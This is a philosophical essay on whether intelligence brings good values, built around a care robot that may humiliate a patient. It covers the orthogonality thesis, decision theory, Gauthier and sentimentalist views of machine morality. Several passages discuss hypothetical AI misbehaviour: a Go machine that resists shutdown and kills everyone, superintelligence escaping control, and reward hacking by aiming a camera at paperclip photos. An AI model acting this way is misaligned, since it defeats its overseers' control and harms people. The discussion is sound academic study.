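Hume thought that all reasoning either traces relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or works out causes and effects. Neither kind moves people to act unless they care about something. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to settle his debts, and if he didn't care about that, the total would give him no reason to do anything. Likewise, a nurse may learn that a tablet controls incontinence, but if she is indifferent both to the tablet and to what it controls, this knowledge will not move her to act.

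Hume also argued that passions, his word for desires and emotions alike, cannot be contrary to reason. He held that only something that can be true or false can be contrary to reason, and that a passion can be neither because, unlike a belief, it does not represent anything. He accepted the consequence that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. People do call a desire unreasonable when it depends on a false belief or leads them to choose means that won't work, but Hume thought the fault in those cases is really in the judgement.

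By this standard, a robot reasons badly if it overlooks the visitor despite clear footage or wrongly predicts that the man won't mind, but not if it accurately predicts his embarrassment and then ignores it.

The argument about desires seems to prove too much. Intentions don't describe the world either, yet someone who knowingly intends to spend all of Friday in Paris and all of Friday in London is surely being irrational. Hume even denied that preferring one's own lesser good to one's greater good is contrary to reason, which would mean that most weakness of will isn't irrational. Most of his modern followers therefore keep his neutrality about aims but require an agent's aims, beliefs and choices to fit together.

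### Two robots with the same beliefs

Decision theory makes this requirement precise. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if an agent's preferences among gambles meet a few conditions, we can assign numbers, called utilities, to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. One condition is transitivity, which requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C as well. None of the conditions restricts what the preferences are about, so Gibbard's Caligula can meet them all.

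In a variant of the earlier armchair case, the numbers are slightly different and the humiliation is likely instead of certain. The robot assigns a value of 100 to a taken tablet, 0 to a missed one, and −*w* to humiliating the man.

| | Announce now | Wait for the visitor to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that he takes the tablet | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Chance of humiliation | 0.8 | 0 |
| Expected utility | 95 − 0.8*w* | 90 |

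Announcing scores higher than waiting when 95 − 0.8*w* is greater than 90, or when *w* is below 6.25. Each extra percentage point of chance that the man takes his tablet is worth 1, so *w* is also the number of percentage points that the robot would give up to spare him a certain humiliation. A robot with *w* at 4 scores the announcement at 91.8 and makes it. A robot with *w* at 10 scores it at 87 and waits. The two robots have the same cameras and probabilities, and both calculate correctly, so faster processors would not change either decision.

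Engineers cannot tell what a robot's values are just from seeing it make the announcement. A robot with *w* at 20 that puts the chance of humiliation at only 0.2 will also speak up, since the expected loss of 4 is less than the gain of 5. This robot gives the man's dignity five times as much weight as the robot with *w* at 4, but it underestimates how likely he is to be humiliated. Footage of the man wincing might raise its estimate above 0.25, and then it would wait. The same footage would not change the decision of the robot with *w* at 4, which would make the announcement even if humiliation were certain.

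John Broome, who devised the case of Lois and her fish, has argued that coherence cannot be completely neutral about aims. In "Can a Humean Be Moderate?" (1993), he imagines Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly, so his preferences are circular. Maurice can reply that staying at home after refusing the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after refusing Rome. But if an agent may count any difference as making a different outcome, nobody ever violates transitivity. For transitivity to rule anything out, we have to say that some differences don't justify a preference, which is a judgement about what it is rational to care about. This is a problem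 for a strict Humean, but it settles little about morality. It might rule out a robot that cares about humiliation only when the visitor is wearing green, though it gives no reason to prefer a *w* of 10 to a *w* of 4.

Decision theory also offers little account of how *w* might change. Müller and Cannon (2021) point out in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that revising utilities plays a very minor role in the theory, although the mathematics allows an agent to hold its probabilities fixed and update its utilities.

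### What the orthogonality thesis claims

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) extended the Humean picture to machines of any ability. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. His examples include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and making as many paperclips as possible.

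The word "almost" allows for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may not have the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that can rewrite itself and strongly wants to be unintelligent will not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning.

The thesis doesn't depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an intelligent agent might have desires strong enough to override them, or might never acquire those beliefs. Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit to separate intelligence from rationality in the richer sense. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because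 the man could plan superbly either way. Likewise, Bostrom argues, even if a fully rational agent would grasp the moral facts and act on them, a machine could plan brilliantly without whatever faculty this takes.

So a moral rationalist can accept the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom can agree that the robot with *w* at zero might be irrational in Smith's or Korsgaard's sense and still hold that it might be extremely intelligent in his own sense.

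Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis. He concedes that the original is false taken literally, since some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence ("I want to be much less efficient!") and others are so complicated that an agent might need twenty years to check what its goal was. He sets such goals aside and claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal.

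His argument starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal we give it. Nobody could build AIXI, because no computer can carry out its calculations. But we can imagine a similar agent with a goal G designing the best machine for achieving G that could run in our universe. If it would succeed, then an efficient machine with goal G is possible, whoever builds it. Anyone who denies this must hold that, for some goal, a highly motivated society with huge resources and a million years could never build an efficient machine.

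One weakness is that maximising a reward signal is not quite the same as having a goal. Petersen (2016) notes in *Superintelligence as superethical* that a machine rewarded through a camera pointed at a pile of paperclips may learn to keep the camera on photographs of paperclips instead.

Armstrong has another argument that avoids this difficulty. Suppose engineers have an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. They connect it to a simpler program that queries it about each option and picks the one that best serves G. Together they form a superintelligent agent with goal G. A care robot could have the same design with much simpler parts. Its predictor gives a 0.95 chance that the man takes the tablet and a 0.8 chance of humiliation, and its chooser uses only the first number. Anyone who thinks that enough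 intelligence would exclude this aim has to explain why the predictor would become less accurate when engineers connect it to this chooser. Because that is hard to explain, the possibility claim is very plausible, at least for intelligence in the sense of prediction and planning.

Armstrong also doubts that all superintelligent machines would end up with the same few goals. He repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. People with immoral goals who suspected that their machine's aims would drift towards morality would do all they could to stop it, and all of them would have to fail for every machine to end up with moral goals.

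### Possibility and likelihood

The thesis doesn't establish how likely bad aims are. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers on AI risk defend only the possibility of such aims and then rely on a stronger claim, which exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. Bostrom and Armstrong are more careful. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent machine a chosen goal, and Armstrong thinks it gives designers little more than a warning. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes a similarly modest claim that training a system to be very good at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare.

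Some recent objections to the orthogonality thesis bear on how likely capable systems without good sense are, but do not refute the claim that such systems are possible. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which draws on science fiction to test and improve robot behaviour, argues that its results challenge the thesis because systems with broad knowledge of the real world seem to acquire common sense naturally. But examples of sensible models, however many, cannot show that a capable model without good sense is impossible. They are evidence of what current training methods tend to produce, and developers can later change a model's values by fine-tuning it (training it further on selected examples).

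*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues more narrowly that language models already understand morality well enough to be much less prone to exploit a badly worded goal. People who worry about paperclip machines often assume instead that a superintelligent system would take its instructions absurdly literally. The argument is a good reason to doubt that route to disaster, but it gives no reassurance about a robot that understands exactly why the man would be humiliated and has *w* at 4.

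*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues against separating intelligence from values. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved in organisms that had to survive, so what an animal learns depends on what it needs. Intelligence that evolved this way has values built in, and the paper concludes that paperclip scenarios are highly unrealistic. Bostrom would accept much of the premise, since he expects evolved aliens to care about food, injury and offspring, and perhaps about their reputations. He denies only that an artificial mind has to care about these things. Values that help an organism flourish are also not necessarily moral ones. A cat's values, for example, lead it to kill mice.

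### Whether greater intelligence could bring better aims

If Kant was right that a fully rational agent is also a moral one, and agents become more rational as they become more intelligent, then machines should become more moral as their abilities grow, whatever their designers intended. *Against Coercion* (2026) welcomes this prospect. It argues that if moral realism is true (good and bad are objective) and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will adopt the objective values even if its designers want something else.

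But a machine might get better at planning without becoming more rational in Kant's sense, as the man who ignores future Tuesdays might. A 2015 essay on Oxford University Press's blog adds that even if rational agents converge on the same values, this applies only to agents with conscious goals, plans and values. According to the essay, a machine might be extremely effective at changing its surroundings without being such an agent.

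Müller and Cannon start from the standard argument that AI threatens human survival. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and its second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. A system that escapes human control needs general intelligence, the broad ability that people have, but more of it. The orthogonality thesis holds for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective means to a given goal. Combining the premises is therefore equivocation.

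Müller and Cannon take general intelligence to include the ability to step outside a task and ask what matters in the wider situation. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. A program that only optimises its moves doesn't do this. Defenders of the standard argument imagine a chess or Go machine that does step outside the game, realises that it can't win if someone switches it off, and works out that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can realise all this couldn't also realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find it arbitrary to allow the machine the first set of thoughts but not the second.

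Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine can consider these thoughts but might not accept them. Intelligence also involves rejecting falsehoods, so a more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more victories at Go", then the claim that keeping promises is better, other things being equal, is false, and an intelligent Go machine will see that. If "better" means something else, such as causing less suffering, the machine can agree that keeping promises is better and still ask why it should care.

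He makes a similar point about reflecting on goals. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible may well consider whether it should protect ecosystems instead. It needs some criterion for comparing the two goals, and until it changes its goal, that criterion is the number of paperclips. By that criterion, it should nearly always keep the goal it has. Häggström does describe an exception, in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems, and offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The first machine calculates that agreeing would lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its own goal.

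This reply works well against the idea that reflection alone must improve an agent's aims. But it assumes an agent with one fixed final goal that settles every comparison, and Häggström admits that relying on this assumption is somewhat circular, because the dispute is partly about whether such goals would survive great intelligence. People don't obviously have goals of this kind. When a nurse decides that she has been too keen on punctuality, she may be applying a deeper aim she had all along, as a Humean would say, or she may have come to see that punctuality matters less than she thought. Müller and Cannon can point out that people revise their goals, but a Humean can describe these revisions as applications of deeper aims, so they don't settle the dispute.

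Häggström also gives three conditions that would have to hold for morality to correct the machine: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them makes it act accordingly. Philosophers dispute all three. The words "genuine moral agent" in *Against Coercion* therefore matter a great deal, because an AI would not adopt the objective values if only the first condition held. Even if all three hold, people might not like the result. If the moral truth were that we should maximise pleasure, for example, a superintelligent machine might convert human brains into some more efficient source of it.

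*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) uses "wisdom" for the ability that Müller and Cannon describe, which involves asking whether a goal deserves to be optimised. It uses "intelligence" for accepting a goal and optimising for it. The paper argues that the two must be distinct because, if intelligence implied wisdom, the orthogonality thesis would be false. This argument is unlikely to persuade Müller and Cannon, because they already reject the thesis for general intelligence. In practice, though, both positions give us reason not to assume that a care robot that plans better will also question the purpose of its plans.

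### Petersen's argument from learned goals

Petersen gives a more detailed reason for hope, arguing that a machine will have to learn what its final goal is because programmers can't answer every question about it in advance. Even "maximise paperclips" is too vague for a machine to follow. It leaves open whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips in a world with no paper left to clip. Similarly, "Remind him to take his tablets" leaves open whether a reminder counts if the man is half asleep, or so embarrassed that he pretends not to hear.

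However, learning a final goal seems impossible because of what Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine corrects its goal by some further standard, that standard was already its real final goal. If it has no further standard, the change is arbitrary, and the machine hasn't learned anything. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard, since it is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. The machine adjusts its interpretations of the goal, its beliefs and its plans until they support one another.

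Petersen's argument then relies mainly on coherence over time. He borrows Sharon Street's character Hortense, who is indifferent to future Tuesdays and books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save on anaesthetic. She knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to carry her to the hospital. A coherent agent avoids this conflict between present and future selves by making plans that its future selves can share. But software can copy, split and merge, so an advanced machine would find no sharp line between its future selves and its descendants, or between its past selves and the people who designed it. It would therefore treat its designers' goals as relevant to its own, and then everyone's goals, because the designers' goals are bound up with other people's. Petersen suggests that ethical reasoning is plausibly just the process of making all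 these goals cohere.

The last steps are doubtful. A robot that has to interpret "remind him" does have reason to find out what its designers meant. But if they meant "keep missed doses below 5%", the robot will learn that aim, and the man's wish for privacy will matter only through its effect on that figure. And even if there is no sharp line between one version of a program and the next, there is still a difference between the program and the man in the armchair.

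Petersen himself puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30%. He also grants that his argument doesn't apply if engineers can specify a simple goal exactly, for instance by giving the alloy, shape and size of a paperclip, because the machine then has nothing to learn about its goal. This exception perhaps already covers a medication robot whose goal is "tablet gone from the dispenser by 4.15".

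### Gauthier's derivation of morality from self-interest

Even if reason sets no ends, it might still support morality if almost every agent achieved its ends better by accepting moral limits. Hobbes had a version of this idea, and David Gauthier developed a modern one in *Morals by Agreement* (1986).

Two hypothetical delivery robots from rival companies share one charging point. Each can share it, taking half the time, or block it. If both share, each gets 2/3. If both block, each gets 1/3. If one blocks while the other tries to share, the blocker gets 1 and the sharer gets 0. Each robot gets more by blocking, whatever the other does, so if both choose their own best option, each ends up with 1/3 when both could have had 2/3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

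Gauthier calls an agent that always takes the option with the higher payoff a straightforward maximiser. A constrained maximiser cooperates if it expects the other agent to cooperate too, and otherwise defects to protect itself. If agents could always tell which kind they were dealing with, constrained maximisers would do better, because they would get a payoff of 2/3 from one another and nobody could exploit them. Gauthier makes the more realistic assumption that agents can often tell but are sometimes mistaken.

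Let *r* be the share of constrained agents in the population. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained agents recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a constrained agent mistakes a straightforward one for a cooperator and gets exploited. In all other encounters both sides defect and get 1/3.

- A constrained agent starts from 1/3. With probability *rp* it meets and recognises another constrained agent, and gains an extra 1/3. With probability (1 − *r*)*q* it gets exploited and loses its 1/3. It can expect 1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3.
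- A straightforward agent also starts from 1/3. With probability *rq* it exploits a constrained agent, and gains an extra 2/3. It can expect 1/3 + 2*rq*/3.

Constraint pays when the constrained agent can expect more. Subtracting 1/3 from both sides and multiplying by 3 gives *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* > 2*rq*. Dividing by *rq* and rearranging, we get

*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*.

For constraint to be the better policy, successful recognition has to be more than 3 times as likely as exploitation if half the population is constrained, and more than 11 times as likely if only a tenth is. Even if almost everyone is constrained, the ratio has to be above 2. Suppose *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, a ratio of 4. When half the population is constrained, a constrained agent can expect 0.43 and a straightforward one 0.40. When a tenth is constrained, the figures are 0.30 and 0.35, so the straightforward agent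 does better. Gauthier has therefore shown that agents have reason to be constrained when enough others already are and they are good at recognising one another, but a lone cooperator among exploiters has no such reason.

Many critics accept the arithmetic but reject Gauthier's claim that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Once the other robot has moved aside to share the dock, blocking it still earns more than sharing. Parfit imagined a man who takes a drug that makes him irrational for a while, so that a robber's threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what the man does under its influence isn't. This objection matters less to engineers than to philosophers, because if constrained robots earn more, a company has a reason to build them whether or not each act of sharing is rational.

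Peter Danielson applied Gauthier's idea in *Artificial Morality* (1992). He wrote agents as short computer programs, let them examine one another's decision rules, and had them play games such as the prisoner's dilemma. This makes recognition much easier than it is for people, but if each program decides by running the other to see what it will do, neither ever finishes.

Danielson found that a less generous agent could do better than Gauthier's. Gauthier's conditional cooperator cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it, while Danielson's reciprocal cooperator does so only if the other agent would otherwise defect. The two do equally well against each other and against defectors. But when they meet an agent that cooperates with everyone, the conditional cooperator cooperates and gets 2/3, while the reciprocal cooperator defects and gets 1. By the standard of self-interest, the reciprocal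 cooperator is the better-designed agent because it exploits those who would never retaliate.

### People who cannot reciprocate

The man in the armchair is like the agent that cooperates with everyone, since he will take his tablets and let the robot recharge in his hallway whether or not it respects his privacy. In Gauthier's derivation, the only benefit of constraint is the extra 1/3 that comes from other agents who cooperate in return. Without that gain, a constrained agent can expect at best what a straightforward one gets. Gauthier accepted the implication, writing that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality".

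He did not think this excluded old people, because they had earned their care by working earlier in life. This answer makes sense for a human community in which each generation looks after the last and expects the same from the next. A young nurse has benefited from the man's taxes and will be old herself one day. Neither is true of the robot. The man's past work may explain why the nurse owes him something, but it will not help the robot achieve its current aims.

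Defenders of Gauthier can reply that dependent people have protectors. If the man's daughter cares how the robot treats him, anyone who wants her cooperation has a reason to treat him well. This covers many people, but it protects them only as much as somebody else cares how they are treated, so a man whose family never visits gets no protection. The reply also gives up a simplification in Gauthier's theory, since he wanted to derive morality without assuming that the parties care about one another.

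Another reply is that patients have more power than they seem to, because they can complain, mute the robot or cancel the contract. Suppose that the robot in the worked example gives no weight to humiliation but counts a complaint as a loss of 10. If the man complains with probability *c* whenever it humiliates him, the expected loss from the announcement is 0.8 × 10 × *c*, or 8*c*. Announcing gains 5, so the robot waits only if *c* is above 0.625. It will wait if he complains two times out of three, but it will announce if he complains half the time or if a stroke has left him unable to speak and so to complain.

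Gauthier's defenders can also say that he was explaining only the part of morality that binds people who feel nothing for one another, and that we look after dependent people out of affection and sympathy. This is probably the best answer for human beings, most of whom have some sympathy for a man in this situation. But a robot with *w* at zero has none, and Gauthier's theory gives it no reason to acquire any.

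## The view that moral sensitivity needs feeling

Raising *w* would make the robot wait until the visitor had gone, but it might not make the robot care about the man. Sentimentalists think it would not, because they hold that moral judgement depends on emotions such as sympathy, guilt and indignation. On their view, an agent that has never felt anything might learn which acts people condemn but not see what is wrong with those acts.

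Hume was a sentimentalist. Decision theorists kept his claim that reason sets no aims but mostly dropped his account of where moral aims come from. He thought we tell virtue from vice by the approval or disapproval we feel when we consider how someone behaves, and that feelings pass between people through sympathy, as motion passes between strings tuned alike. On this account, a guest with ordinary sympathy would wince along with the man in the armchair.

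### Coeckelbergh's psychopathic robots

In 2010 the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argued that robots that follow moral rules but have no emotions would be "psychopathic", and dangerous for that reason. He restates the argument in *Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2015). Rules conflict and don't cover every case, and people cope partly because their emotions help them tell morally different cases apart. A robot with the rules but not the emotions would resemble someone who can recite what morality forbids but is unmoved by it. Coeckelbergh had both care robots and military robots in mind, and he thought military robots without emotions would be a great moral threat.

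Coeckelbergh proposed robots that learn to appear emotional, and so to appear fully moral. He did not conclude that engineers must give robots real feelings. Current robots have none, and he doubted that anyone could ever establish that a robot did. Such a robot might seem like a psychopath who is better at charming people, but Coeckelbergh replied that people also depend on appearances with one another, since nobody can see into a colleague's mind to check that her concern is real. Coeckelbergh (2009) had already suggested that a non-human's performance counts morally, not its intentional state.

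Critics such as Robert and Linda Sparrow object that old people who feel loved by a robot are happy only because they are deluded. Coeckelbergh's *Are emotional robots deceptive?* breaks this objection into separate charges. The charge that the robot intends to deceive fails because a robot without consciousness has no intentions. The charge that its emotions are artificial applies equally to characters in films and games, and people respond to those happily. Coeckelbergh thinks we should ask whether an emotional response suits the situation, which both people and robots have to learn. He still advises designers who want people to trust their robots to avoid making ones that seem deceptive.

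His two positions are consistent only if appearing to have emotions can remove whatever makes the rule-follower dangerous. A robot that puts on a sorrowful face after announcing the tablet hasn't helped anyone. To respond suitably, it would have to notice the humiliation before speaking, and the face would then add little. So the argument about psychopathic robots seems to be about what emotions enable people to do, and it leaves open whether something other than an emotion could do the same.

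### Véliz's argument from pain

Carissa Véliz (2021) thinks that moral sensitivity requires feeling. In *Moral zombies*, she borrows the zombie from philosophy of mind, an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no experiences. A moral zombie would donate to charity and insult people much as we do, but without any guilt or pleasure. Véliz argues that such a creature would not be a moral agent. Algorithms resemble it in some of their functions, and she argues that they aren't moral agents either.

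1. To understand what it is to inflict pain, an agent must have felt pain.
2. An entity that does not feel cannot value anything.
3. A being that does not value anything cannot act for moral reasons.
4. A moral agent must understand what it is to inflict pain and be able to act for moral reasons.
5. So an entity that does not feel is not a moral agent.

Véliz supports the first premise by imagining a woman who asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. The zombie steps off, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason the woman gave if it has never felt pain. She doesn't require the agent to have had the same pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. On her view, a care robot would need some experience of pleasure and pain, but it would not need to have been incontinent.

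The second premise applies directly to *w*. Véliz writes that for an AI that feels nothing, values are at most items on a list, perhaps ranked by a number that represents "weightiness". The robot with *w* at 10 waits for the visitor to leave and the robot with *w* at 4 doesn't, but on her view neither values the man's dignity.

The third premise draws on the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, who holds that a person deserves moral praise for doing the right thing only if she does it for the reasons that make it right. Véliz considers a robot that offers to carry a woman's heavy groceries. She argues that the woman's difficulty serves as an instruction to the robot rather than a reason, because the robot has no desire to relieve her and does not know what aching arms feel like.

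The word "value" may mean different things in these premises. If valuing something requires having feelings about it, the second premise is close to a definition, but the third needs more support, since a tired nurse can protect a patient's privacy for his sake while feeling nothing in particular. If valuing something means giving it weight and acting accordingly, the third premise is plausible, but the second is the claim in dispute. Véliz connects the two senses through motivation. Like Hume, she thinks that sentiments move people to act morally and that beliefs alone don't. This connection works only if nothing but a felt sentiment could move an agent.

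Véliz also says that we can only programme an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. This fairly described the software she discussed in 2021, such as systems that select job candidates or find customers for poor-quality colleges. But a language model today will often change its plan if a user points out that a visitor can hear. Véliz could reply that the model treats the remark as one more instruction, though its behaviour alone would not show whether she was right.

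She claims that sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, is necessary for moral agency. She does not think it is sufficient, since psychopaths are sentient but lack guilt and remorse.

### Rodogno's comparison with colour

Raffaele Rodogno argued in 2016 that an agent without moral emotions could not fully master the concept of moral wrongness. Semler (2025) sets out Rodogno's argument in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* in order to reject it. Rodogno is a neo-sentimentalist, which means roughly that he thinks calling an act wrong involves judging that certain emotions towards it, such as guilt or anger, are warranted. He imagines a blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequency of everything she touches. She could make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make, but he thinks she could not grasp how colours relate to moods such as calmness,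 because that depends on what the colours look like. He thinks someone without moral emotions would have similar gaps in her grasp of wrongness.

Jen Semler thinks this sets the standard for having a concept too high. The blind woman has the concept of red even if she misses some inferences about it, and she might be able to make those inferences too. She can learn that blue calms people and why, and she might guess that red suggests anger because fire and blood are red. Semler adds that it may be an empirical question whether a system without experiences could use "morally wrong" correctly.

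This is a good reply to the claim that the woman lacks the concept. Rodogno's example is stronger as a warning about unfamiliar cases. A robot that has learned from other people that incontinence embarrasses a man may not realise that he would also hate his guest to hear about his hearing-aid battery. Someone who is easily embarrassed might guess this at once.

### Semler's case for moral agency without consciousness

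Semler imagines a robot with every capacity that engineers could give it except phenomenal consciousness. There is nothing it is like to be this robot, but its information is still available for memory and reasoning. She argues that it could have each of the main capacities that moral agency requires.

An artificial agent without feelings could act intentionally. On the standard theory, an action is intentional if the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way, and Semler argues that these states needn't feel like anything. Kaitlyn takes her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but she doesn't experience believing it. Thea can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling a pang. Many modern Humeans define a desire as a state that combines with beliefs to produce action. If they are right, Véliz needs a further argument to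 derive a requirement of felt emotion from Hume's theory of motivation.

The robot could also have moral concepts. It would not know what pain feels like, but it could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they act and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough for an agent to know its obligations. She thinks that to have moral concepts, an agent must at least tell moral norms from mere conventions and apply the concepts in sophisticated ways, so using moral words is not enough.

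Semler argues that an agent could respond to moral reasons without feeling anything. On Semler's account, this requires identifying morally relevant features, treating them as reasons and adjusting one's decisions to them. Suppose Aleks can get home quickly only by a path on which he would injure a bystander. He could notice that the injury is morally relevant and still not count it against taking the path, like the robot that discounts the humiliation. Someone else might count pain as a reason but be bad at reading faces, like the robot that misses the humiliation. Semler thinks an agent without feelings could avoid both faults. It could learn about someone's pain from another person's report or from the pain's neural correlates, and count that information against an action. It could also change its mind about how to divide money between two people after learning that one had stolen from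 the other.

Finally, the robot could have moral understanding. Semler adopts the philosopher Alison Hills's list of the abilities this involves, all of which are reasoning abilities. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of it, explain it in their own words, infer from the relevant facts that the act is wrong, and do the same for similar cases. Critics say that understanding also needs affective empathy, the capacity to share what another person feels. Semler thinks cognitive empathy, the capacity to represent what the person feels, provides all the information an agent needs. Having been sad doesn't justify someone in claiming to understand depression. And we can understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer even though we can't imagine what it is like to be one.

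Véliz answers that everyone in these examples has felt something. Perhaps people understand that octopus suffering matters because they have felt pain themselves. Semler concedes that nothing in existence has moral understanding without consciousness, and that her claim is to that extent speculative. But she asks why a small amount of experience should make the difference, when people have to go so far beyond their own experience to understand other people's. The answer will be obvious to someone who thinks that only those who have suffered can learn why pain is bad. Semler has probably shifted the burden of proof, as she claims to on the more modest reading of her conclusion, but she hasn't shown that this view is wrong.

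She also says that an agent without experiences could desire that others be well off. It might even have more desires about other people than about itself, because satisfying desires about itself would give it no pleasure. This agent is hypothetical. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), she argues that existing AI systems lack the mental states that intentional action requires and have only minimal moral competence.

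### Attention, weight and understanding

Feelings have at least three roles in human moral life. They draw attention to what matters, give it weight in decisions, and may make it possible to understand why it matters. The argument that feelings are necessary is stronger for some of these roles than for others.

Feeling can direct our attention before any deliberation. Véliz describes how the thought of injuring someone can make our stomachs contract. Software that feels nothing can also interrupt itself. The tutor that Nilgar and colleagues built switched from speech to its screen when it detected a bystander. But the researchers had to decide in advance that bystanders mattered, whereas embarrassment can alert a person to something nobody has warned her about. Yet people's reactions also depend on years of upbringing, and the sentimentalist case does not rule out comparable training for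 a machine that feels nothing.

As for weight, the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio described a patient, Elliott, who had massive damage to part of his prefrontal cortex after tumour surgery. According to an account on Edge, his memory, vocabulary and mathematical reasoning were unaffected, but he lost his emotional capacities and could no longer make decisions. The case fits David Shoemaker's remark, quoted by Véliz, that without emotion all of an agent's options would be "on an equal footing". That may be true of people, but it is not true of the robot with *w* at 10, which ranks waiting above announcing.

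The robot does depend on someone or something to set *w* well. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue that current work on artificial empathy promotes sociopathic behaviour because it overlooks affect and concentrates on inferring or displaying feelings. They call for AI that is artificially vulnerable and fully empathic. Vulnerability would give a robot something of its own to lose, but the robot might then protect its battery at the expense of the man's dignity. Empathy would have to connect the man's losses to the robot's own, and engineers might achieve this with a signal that affects the robot's choices without the robot feeling anything.

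People disagree about what understanding involves, and so about what a substitute for feeling would have to do. If understanding consists of the abilities on Hills's list, a machine without experiences could have it, and examiners could test for it. If it includes knowing from experience how bad humiliation is, such a machine lacks it by definition. *The heart of an AI* uses the more demanding notion. It accepts that a machine may plausibly make moral choices, but holds that current AI has no moral sense because it lacks moral emotions such as sympathy.

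### Arkin's argument from the absence of fear and anger

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who designed an "ethical governor" to restrain armed robots, considers the lack of emotion an advantage in war. According to Semler, Arkin argued in 2010 that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because they lack emotions such as fear and frustration, which interfere with good decisions. For example, a frightened sentry who sees a car approaching a checkpoint may mistake the driver's wave for a threat and shoot, while a machine with no fear of destruction could wait and look again.

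Arkin's argument is strongest on how much weight an agent gives to moral considerations. A soldier whose friend has just died may care less about the lives of nearby civilians, while a machine would give those lives the same weight as before unless someone had designed it to do otherwise. The argument is less clear on what an agent notices, because fear makes people notice some dangers sooner and imagine others. A machine without fear or anger would also normally lack pity. In an essay on the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell recalled an enemy soldier who ran along the top of a trench holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, partly because the trousers made him see the man as a fellow creature. The laws of war would have permitted the shot, so a machine that applied only those laws could have fired.

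Arkin and Coeckelbergh disagree on the empirical question of whether soldiers' pity saves more lives than are lost to their fear and anger. Arkin expects machines without emotions to behave better in war than soldiers do, while Coeckelbergh thinks such machines would be dangerous.

Arkin's argument is about conduct and does not address understanding. Closer To Truth's *Non-conscious on conscious violence* allows that machines may be able to value and respect human life, but not in the way a conscious being can. It traces the complaint that autonomous weapons violate human dignity to this difference. Someone who makes that complaint could accept Arkin's prediction that the weapons would kill fewer civilians and still want to ban them. Véliz could accept it too, because a weapon might comply perfectly with the laws of war without being a moral agent.

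### What each view predicts about the care robot

Coeckelbergh's word "psychopathic" suggests the robot that discounts the humiliation, since that robot knows how the man will feel and is unmoved. But his doubts about rules suggest the robot that misses the humiliation because none of its rules mentions visitors. Rodogno would also expect a robot to miss it, because he thinks an agent without moral emotions will fail at the kind of inference needed to recognise a humiliation as wrong.

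Véliz would predict either fault. She imagines a programmer who tells a system not to make people frown or cry, as a proxy for not making them suffer. The proxy fails when a child needs a vaccination, because the child's tears are then no reason to stop. In the armchair case, the proxy could miss a harm, because a polite man may smile at his guest and change the subject. Even if engineers found a better proxy, she would say that the number the robot assigned to humiliation was not a way of valuing the man.

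Semler would look for a defect in a particular capacity, which engineers might be able to repair, rather than infer any of the faults from the robot's lack of consciousness. Arkin's argument concerns a fault more typical of human carers. After the third snoozed reminder, an exasperated nurse may know that she should lower her voice and still say loudly what the tablet is for. A robot without anger would not fail for that reason, although a bug in its speech module could also make it speak too loudly.

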